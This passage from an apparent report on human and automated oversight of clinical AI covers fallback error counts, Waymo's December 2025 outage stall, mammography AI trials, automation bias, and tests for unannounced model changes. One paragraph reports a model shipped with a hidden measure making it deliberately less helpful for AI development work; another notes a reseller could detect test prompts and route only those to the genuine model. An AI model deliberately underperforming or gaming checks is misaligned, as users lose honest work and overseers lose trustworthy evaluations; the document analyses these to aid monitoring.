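Some detectors of unfamiliar input don't rely on the model's confidence. An isolation forest, for example, repeatedly splits the data at random points, and it usually takes far fewer splits to isolate an unusual image than an ordinary one. Pitale and colleagues suggest combining several different detectors by majority vote, although the detectors might miss the same cases.

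None of these detectors would help much with the drainage-tube fault, because the X-ray looks ordinary and the model assigns its wrong score with high confidence. The oxygen reading is the only check in the table that might reveal the mistake, because it uses information the model didn't have.

### Counting the fallback's errors

Suppose a model errs on 2% of cases. A monitor catches 90% of those errors but also wrongly stops 3% of good outputs, and the fallback errs on 5% of the cases it handles. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 200 errors. The monitor stops 180 of them and misses 20. It also stops 294 of the 9,800 good outputs. The fallback therefore handles 474 cases, or 4.7%, and gets about 24 of them wrong. With the 20 errors the monitor missed, the whole system makes about 44 errors, or 0.44%.

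This is less than a quarter of the model's own error rate, but more than half of the remaining errors come from the fallback. Two changes to the assumptions make the result considerably worse:

| Per 10,000 cases | Original figures | Stricter monitor | Fallback weak on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors that get through | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Cases the fallback handles | 474 | 1,170 | 474 |
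| Fallback errors | 24 | 59 | 69 |
| Total errors | 44 | 69 | 89 |

The stricter monitor catches 95% of the model's errors but wrongly stops 10% of good outputs. It halves the errors that get through, yet total errors rise because the fallback now handles many cases that the model had answered correctly, and gets some of them wrong. A designer who judged the monitor only by how many errors it caught would choose the system that makes more errors overall.

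The last column assumes that the fallback errs on 30% of the cases that the model got wrong, and on 5% of the others. This is probably more realistic than a flat 5%, since a faint or blurred image is hard for any reader. The hospital should therefore test the fallback on the cases that the monitor stops, because a test on ordinary images would underestimate its error rate on those cases.

The hospital also needs to do the calculation for missed collapses alone. Its main model misses 5 in 100, so even with a perfect fallback, the monitor would have to catch at least 80% of those misses to meet the limit of 1 in 100. Measuring the monitor's catch rate takes many known errors. Model A missed 50 patients in the hospital's test of 1,000. If a monitor caught 45 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 78% to 97%, with the lower end just below the required 80%.

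### When every unit stops at once

A fallback that is safe for one machine may not be safe for hundreds. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. The wait is usually short when only one car is stopped at one broken light.

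Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave its California regulator more detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest workers had to retrieve the car manually.

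The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figures don't give a failure rate per dark signal.

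The backlog grew because the requests had a common cause. If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number they receive from 10 a minute to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Those cars then hold up others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another and suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could add to the delays caused by the staff shortage.

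Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support that view, but the software also included the rule that cars should wait in the road for an answer. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe stop needs a minimum standard, and that a car perhaps shouldn't be classed as fully self-driving if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

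Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests. Its product director told a city hearing that the company can also notify the fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars needn't ask for confirmation at traffic lights that are out (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This prevents the backlog by removing a check. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff had told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, which Waymo could find in its records.

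Later mass stoppages had different causes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Later that month, a congressman proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). Before a storm in November, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere. Reducing the fleet in advance seems sensible, but it works only for problems that someone can forecast.

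The hospital could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 100 hospitals, each taking 10,000 images a year, use the alarm and share a team of remote radiologists as the fallback. The monitor would normally send the team about 130 images a day. If an update to the X-ray machines made every image look unfamiliar, the team would receive about 2,700 a day. The hospitals need to decide in advance which images the team should read first and when to return to their old procedures.

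### Shared dependencies and failover drills

An event that makes a fallback necessary can also disable it. The San Francisco power cut affected traffic lights, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also knocked out cellular networks, which robotaxis use to reach remote staff. Waymo had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

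A shared cloud provider creates the same risk. Suppose the hospital's two models come from different developers and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. But if both run on the same provider, and its outages cause half of each model's downtime, they will be down together for more than four hours a year.

The hospital can find such dependencies by listing what each part needs to work, including power, network, login service and cloud region, and looking for items on both the main system's list and the fallback's. The radiologist's screen probably uses the same hospital network as the alarm. If so, the hospital needs a different fallback for network failures, such as reading images on the X-ray machine's own display.

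A list can miss things, so the hospital also needs failover drills, in which staff deliberately stop the main system and observe whether the fallback takes over. ASTM requires that a recovery function's output be available at the moment the monitor selects it, and a drill tests exactly that. For the X-ray alarm, a drill might go like this:

1. Put an extra radiologist on duty, so that no patient depends on the outcome.
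2. Stop the main model without telling the ward, and measure how long it takes until someone has correctly read the next image.
3. Repeat the test with the network, the login service and the cloud connection cut off one at a time.
4. Send the fallback as many images as it would receive if the monitor rejected everything.
5. Restart the main model and check that no image was lost or read twice.

Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts, but these didn't show what would happen when requests came in faster than staff could handle them. The high-volume test in step 4 is meant to find the point at which this happens.

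How often to hold drills depends on how long a broken fallback could go unnoticed. If the fallback breaks silently once every five years on average and the hospital tests it once a year, each fault will go unnoticed for about six months, so the fallback will be out of order roughly 10% of the time. Monthly drills would reduce this to less than 1%. A fallback that handles some cases every day needs fewer drills, because staff would soon notice if it stopped. The hospital can give it daily cases by sending it a small random sample of ordinary images, which also provides a running estimate of its error rate.

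## Using people as the second decision-maker

When a monitor sends an image to a radiologist, the hospital relies on the radiologist to see what the model missed. The best evidence on how well this works comes from breast-cancer screening, because two readers and a rule for resolving disagreements were standard there long before AI.

### Double reading and arbitration

In many European programmes, two trained readers examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel makes the final decision, which is called arbitration. Centres differ in which cases they arbitrate. In Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, one of the two London centres arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case that either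 reader wants to recall.

The readers' independence also varies. Germany requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Imperial College London explains that in the UK, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision. Kohli estimated that people's errors may overlap less than those of language models, but a second reader who sees the first reader's answer loses some of that advantage.

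*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In a programme that finds 5 per 1,000, about one cancer in eleven would be missed without the second reader. Both readers also miss some of the same cancers. In retrospective studies, 20–30% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

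### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could show which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. With AI, the procedure was:

1. Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
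2. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but they were told to read the scan without the marks first.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, and could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

If the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of the women, the scan went to ordinary double reading. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report the results at screening:

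| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the AI group, screening found 29% more cancers per woman and required 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false positives. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers over the following two years.

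*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. ecancer reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval also includes no difference and an increase of up to 18%.

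Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, so most of the gain came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Of those, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which makes it less likely that the AI mainly found harmless cancers.

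### What MASAI shows about replacing a reader

For about 92% of the women in the AI group, one radiologist with AI replaced two radiologists, and the results were at least as good on average. However, the software never cleared a woman by itself, and it wasn't an independent second reader, because the researchers deliberately let it influence the radiologists. They hoped a high score would make the radiologists look more closely and a low score would make them less likely to recall healthy women.

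The trial changed both the number of readers and what they knew, so it can't show how well a radiologist and an AI would do if each read the scan without seeing the other's answer. It also involved 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing whether AI could replace a radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the trial's radiologists could not see the AI's results. AuntMinnie reports that one radiologist plus AI performed on par with two radiologists.

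### How arbitration can cancel the benefit

Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with Google's AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases. The records covered 39 months, so the team could count 371 cancers that were diagnosed only after that screening, either between rounds or at the next one. Their percentages imply these counts:

| Of the 371 later cancers | Two people | One person and AI |
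|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

Before arbitration, the AI looked like an excellent second reader because it flagged many cancers that people had missed. The arbitrators then rejected most of those flags, partly with good reason. In 36 of the 84 cases where they overruled a correct AI recall and the cancer's position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. The AI also raised many false alarms, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of 3,124 healthy women.

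Overall, one person plus AI did about as well as two people. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. A hospital that measures only how often its model and its radiologist both miss a patient would overlook this problem. It should count the errors that remain after the final decision.

Replacing a person also means missing some cases the person would have caught. In another study of NHS data, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader increased the number of cancers detected before arbitration but missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found.

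### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the drop in accuracy on wrong suggestions may come from the cases themselves, but experience didn't remove the bias.

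Suppose the hospital's radiologist would miss 10% of collapsed lungs when working alone, and the model misses 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5 of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung would be missed by both. If the radiologist instead clears half of the patients the model missed because the alarm didn't sound, both miss 2.5 in 100, well above the hospital's limit of 1.

Lång and colleagues concluded that there was no harmful automation bias in MASAI, since false positives did not increase. That is evidence only against too much trust in high scores. Too much trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers, and the later interval-cancer results are reassuring about that risk, at least on average. Lång and colleagues also warned that good results could lead to over-reliance over time.

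### Looking for rare errors

Checking becomes harder when there is almost never anything to find. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 30,464 in the AI group had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers in those women's scans. That is about one cancer per 5,000 scans, or one per 100 hours of work at 50 scans an hour.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a separate set, in which half had cancer, they missed 12%.

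A radiologist may miss a larger share of a model's errors as those errors become rarer, and this can cancel an improvement in the model. If the model misses 5% of patients and the radiologist misses 12% of those, both miss 0.6%. If an update cuts the model's misses to 2%, but the radiologist then misses 30% of those because they are rarer, both still miss 0.6%. The real effect could be smaller or larger, but the hospital shouldn't assume that a radiologist will keep catching the same share of a better model's errors.

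### Losing the skill

A person who takes over when the model stops must be able to do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, and afterwards they used it on only some days.

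The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have come to depend on the highlighting, but the study can't establish this because it didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. They may instead have been more rushed, since the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with heavier workloads or a different mix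 of patients explaining part of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, so they may have lost the habit of searching as carefully instead.

Either explanation would be a problem for a backup. Unlike an automatic fallback, a radiologist needs regular practice. The hospital could provide it by turning off the alarm's output for some sessions while a second radiologist checks the images. MASAI's radiologists had such practice because they rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI. The trial therefore doesn't show how well they would read unaided after years of using AI for every scan.

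### Who looks first

The hospital can arrange the work in three ways. If the AI goes first, the radiologist sees its answer before looking at the image. This helps put urgent cases at the front of the queue, but gives the AI the most influence over the radiologist. If the radiologist goes first, they record an answer, then see the AI's and may revise their own. If both work blind, neither answer affects the other, and someone else settles disagreements.

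Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared the first two orders in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also asked for a colleague's opinion less often when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first didn't slow the work. It seems to preserve independence, but it may also make people defend their first answer against good advice.

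Working blind preserves independence best because neither reader can follow the other's answer, but it requires more arbitration, and the arbitrator usually sees both answers. The hospital could let the AI call a doctor immediately when it finds a collapse, and have a radiologist read the remaining images without seeing the AI's scores. The radiologist would still know that the AI had raised no alarm on those images, unless the hospital mixed in some that had triggered one.

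EDITH, a much larger randomised trial in the UK, is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). One group gets ordinary double reading. In another, AI looks for cancers after one person has read the scan. In the third, AI reads the scan first and its score determines whether one or two people read it, as in MASAI. The first centre, in Cambridgeshire, had started by 23 November 2026, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028. EDITH will also record how long readers have been working and how many scans they read in a batch, which should help show when their attention fades. Because the two AI groups differ in the number of readers as well as in the order, the trial won't isolate the effect of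 order.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to check any match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. Each person must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must separately verify and confirm the match before the organisation using the system acts on it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Like the Act's other requirements for Annex III systems, it applies from 2 December 2027.

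The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could remove the second check from many of the decisions that matter most to the people identified.

Under Recital 73, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the system's operator. Automatic entries in the system's logs can be enough to record their checks. Article 14(5) requires separate verification but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. Suppose each officer working alone would accept 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, they both accept the same false match only 4% of the time. If the second officer sees the first one's confirmation and goes along with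 it 80% of the time, the second check only lowers the share of false matches accepted from 20% to 16%.

Even officers who work separately look at the same two pictures. The software searches many faces for the closest resemblance, so the people it wrongly matches are likely to look alike to the officers too. Information from outside the pictures, such as where the listed person is known to have been that day, would make the second check more independent.

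### Testing the human check

A reviewer can start with the override rate, the share of the AI's answers that people reject. If the hospital's model is wrong on 200 of 10,000 images and staff overrule it 10 times, they have corrected at most 5% of its errors. A high rate isn't necessarily good either. Warren and colleagues' arbitrators were right far more often than wrong when they overruled the AI, but their mistakes led to unnecessary recalls or to cancers being found later. Reviewers should therefore look up what happened to the patients and count correct and incorrect overrides separately.

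Staff can't override errors they don't notice, so the hospital also needs seeded errors, which are cases with a known answer that the model got wrong. The hospital can adapt Evans and colleagues' method by having someone outside the reading room add old images of collapsed lungs that the model missed to the normal queue, and remove each one before the ward acts on it. Like the monitor, the radiologist must catch at least 80% of the model's misses. To support that with 95% confidence, the radiologist must catch all of 14 seeded cases, or at least 21 of 22. The hospital should add the cases slowly, because a sudden run of collapsed lungs would alert the staff and make them look better at catching misses than they usually are.

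The hospital can also hide who made the first reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the first reader's marks on every case, but for half of the cases they weren't told whether the marks came from a person or the AI. If staff accept the same wrong mark more often when they know it came from the AI, they trust the software too much.

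Time per case is easy to collect from the logs. If a radiologist normally needs about a minute to read a chest X-ray but confirms most of the model's answers within five seconds, they are probably approving those answers without reading the images properly. Spending longer on a case doesn't prove that someone read it carefully, so reviewers should compare the times with the results on seeded cases. They should also check the workload, since a radiologist who receives 100 images an hour has only 36 seconds for each.

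Finally, the person needs the authority to say no. MASAI's radiologists were instructed to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they evidently felt free to disagree with the software. At the hospital, a reviewer could ask who may switch the alarm off overnight, whether that person needs a manager's approval, and what happened to the last person who did it. If nobody has ever switched it off, the next failover drill could give the most junior doctor on duty a plainly wrong answer from the model.

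## Finding out that something has changed

The hospital's arrangement may now include two models, a monitor, a fallback and several radiologists, and its baseline assessment covers one version of each. Developers usually announce new models, but many other changes are unannounced, and some happen without anyone deciding to make them.

### Where changes happen

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, groups changes into those that affect the model, the system around it, its safeguards and the people responsible for it. The computers that run the model and the patients it sees can also change. Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to write up the alarm's findings. Its list might then look like this:

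| Layer | Example | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and fine-tuning | The developer retrains model A on new images | The developer |
| Compression | The supplier stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money | The supplier |
| System prompt | The language model's standing instructions now ask for shorter findings | The software vendor |
| Tools and data sources | Oxygen readings arrive every ten minutes instead of every minute | The IT department |
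| Filters and thresholds | Someone raises the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 | Whoever did it |
| Serving software and hardware | The cloud provider moves the model to a different kind of chip | The cloud provider |
| Human oversight | The night radiologist now covers two hospitals | The head of radiology |
| Population and environment | A new trauma unit brings in more untreated patients | Perhaps nobody |

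Nobody hears about all of these changes, and some look too minor to report. Schnurr gives the example of a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings screen to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same.

### Why a version name guarantees little

The supplier controls a model's version name. At best, the same name means the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, while the rest of the system can still change. Sometimes even the weights change under the same name. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model about twice its size, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but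 customers who didn't read it could easily have missed the change.

A supplier can also alter a model's behaviour through safeguards that users can't see. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a measure that made it less effective at helping to develop advanced AI models. The Russian news item *Anthropic ввела в Claude тихий саботаж разработки моделей машинного обучения* (2026) quotes the model's documentation, which lists prompt changes, steering of the model's internal activity and light fine-tuning as possible methods. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company backtracked within days. Customers who had read the documentation knew about the measure, but they couldn't tell which of their answers it had weakened.

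Faults can have the same effect. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about ten and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). OpenAI opened another incident, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), on 27 October.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

The best-documented case is from August and September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the details:

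| Bug | Effect | Models | Started | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, later on other companies' platforms |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

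The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because a user's later requests tended to go to the same server. On Amazon's platform, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%, so customers using the same model on different platforms could have had very different experiences.

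The compiler bug had been present for months. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that it had been masking, much as one redundant model can mask the failure of another. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

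Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these didn't reveal the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' complaints to its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's traffic change.

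A test can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls from 90% to 89.8%. On a test of 1,000 freshly drawn questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls to about 85%, which the test would probably reveal, but only if its questions pass through the affected servers. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

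Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to reduce delays.
- On 26 March it introduced a feature that deleted old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
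- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new instruction. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) notes that many Anthropic staff had also been using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had started doing less research before editing code. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms match closely. She could do this audit because she had detailed logs from before and after the changes.

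### Testing for unannounced changes

A customer should first pin a version, which means requesting a particular dated model instead of whatever is newest. This prevents planned upgrades from arriving unexpectedly, but the customer still has to check that the supplier's service stays the same.

If the hospital runs the X-ray model on its own computers, it can easily check for changes. It can confirm that the model file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, is still the same, and run the same 200 images through the whole system every night. The scores should match the previous night's apart from tiny rounding differences. A language model on someone else's servers is harder to check because its answers vary even when nothing has changed.

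A customer can detect a change by comparing samples of answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The customer sends the same prompts several times at the baseline and again later, then counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character. Suppose two old answers match at 30 positions on average, two new answers also match at 30, but an old and a new answer match at only 24. The distance between the samples is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. It would be near zero if nothing had changed. To check whether a distance of 12 could be due to chance, the customer mixes all the answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

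With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the method had a median detection rate of 77% for altered models, such as compressed ones. In summer 2024, it flagged the Llama models offered by 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the weights Meta had published. Some other tests also need a copy of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that compares each answer with about 100 from a local copy.

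Newer tests are cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose among a few letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. Their test collects 50 answers to each of five such questions and costs less than five cents. In trials with 16 current models, it nearly always detected when another model had replaced the expected one. It can also signal a change when only a setting has changed, and it can't determine the cause.

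Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for inputs on which a model is almost undecided between two first words. At the setting that makes answers least random, the model gives most inputs the same first word every time, but on these it varies between two words. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one word appears. Their routine check sends five such inputs three times each. If nothing has changed and the ties are even, a single input gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five do so only about once in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 services showed a lasting change, including the one that Together AI had redirected.

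Some services also return the probabilities behind each word, which reveal even smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded these probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, so a hospital that used two such services would expect one or two a year. Almost all affected openly available models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. The changes are unconfirmed, since the only two companies that replied to questions about earlier cases wouldn't give details. The method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. However, only 23% of the services the team could reach returned the probabilities.

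Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 a year. If the hospital repeats the test after each alarm and acts only when both results agree, it can cut the number to about one a year, provided the two results are independent.

The test prompts should also reach the model by the same route as real cases. Anthropic's changes in spring 2026 affected Claude Code but not direct access to the models, so a customer who used Claude Code but tested the model directly would have found nothing wrong. Miao and colleagues add that a dishonest reseller could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Including ordinary-looking cases in the test makes it harder to recognise.

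### Watching inputs and disagreements

Fixed test images can't show whether the patients have changed, so the hospital has to track details of the incoming images, such as their average exposure, the machines they come from and the patients' ages. It should also track how often the monitor sends an image to the fallback.

The disagreement rate between the two models is another useful signal, and it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. In the earlier example with independent errors, the models disagreed on about 400 of 10,000 images a year, or about 33 a month. The monthly number typically varies by about 6 by chance, so a month with 50 disagreements would be worth investigating.

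A fall in disagreements can be as serious as a rise. When model A's update tripled the pair's joint failure rate, the models went from disagreeing on 9 in 100 patients with a collapsed lung to disagreeing on 3 in 100. Someone watching only for a rise would have taken this as good news. A new X-ray machine that causes both models to make the same mistakes may not change the disagreement rate, so the hospital also needs to watch the inputs.

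### When an update disturbs other systems

A change can also cause trouble in a system that nobody touched. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward afterwards. It sounds an alarm sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk, and later for the rest to reduce false alarms.
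- System D helps to allocate beds, partly using C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

System A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. An approved change control plan covers the update, so it probably doesn't legally count as a substantial modification of A. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores, and the same score now corresponds to a different group of patients.

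Some invented numbers show how this could do harm. Suppose the old version of A rated 200 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, and the new one correctly rates 80 of these lower. A test of A alone would show only this improvement, but System C now waits longer before sounding an alarm for those 80. If 10 of them deteriorate, and C misses 5% of such cases with its strict limits but 15% with its loose ones, expected misses among them rise from 0.5 to 1.5. D may also release beds sooner, because C now makes its estimates under conditions in which nobody has tested them.

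To prevent this, the hospital needs a map of which systems and people use each output, and what they use it for. When A changes, staff follow the map to B and C, and then from C to D. Before the update goes live, they can run both versions of A on the same recent patients and count how many move to a different risk group. If many do, the hospital could keep sending the old scores to B and C until their vendors have adjusted the two systems.

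The map is useful only if somebody reports the change. Schnurr finds that the EU AI Act largely does not specify how companies in a supply chain should notify one another of modifications, so the hospital's contracts should require advance notice. The hospital should also ask its own departments to report changes to settings, equipment and staffing.

### The change record

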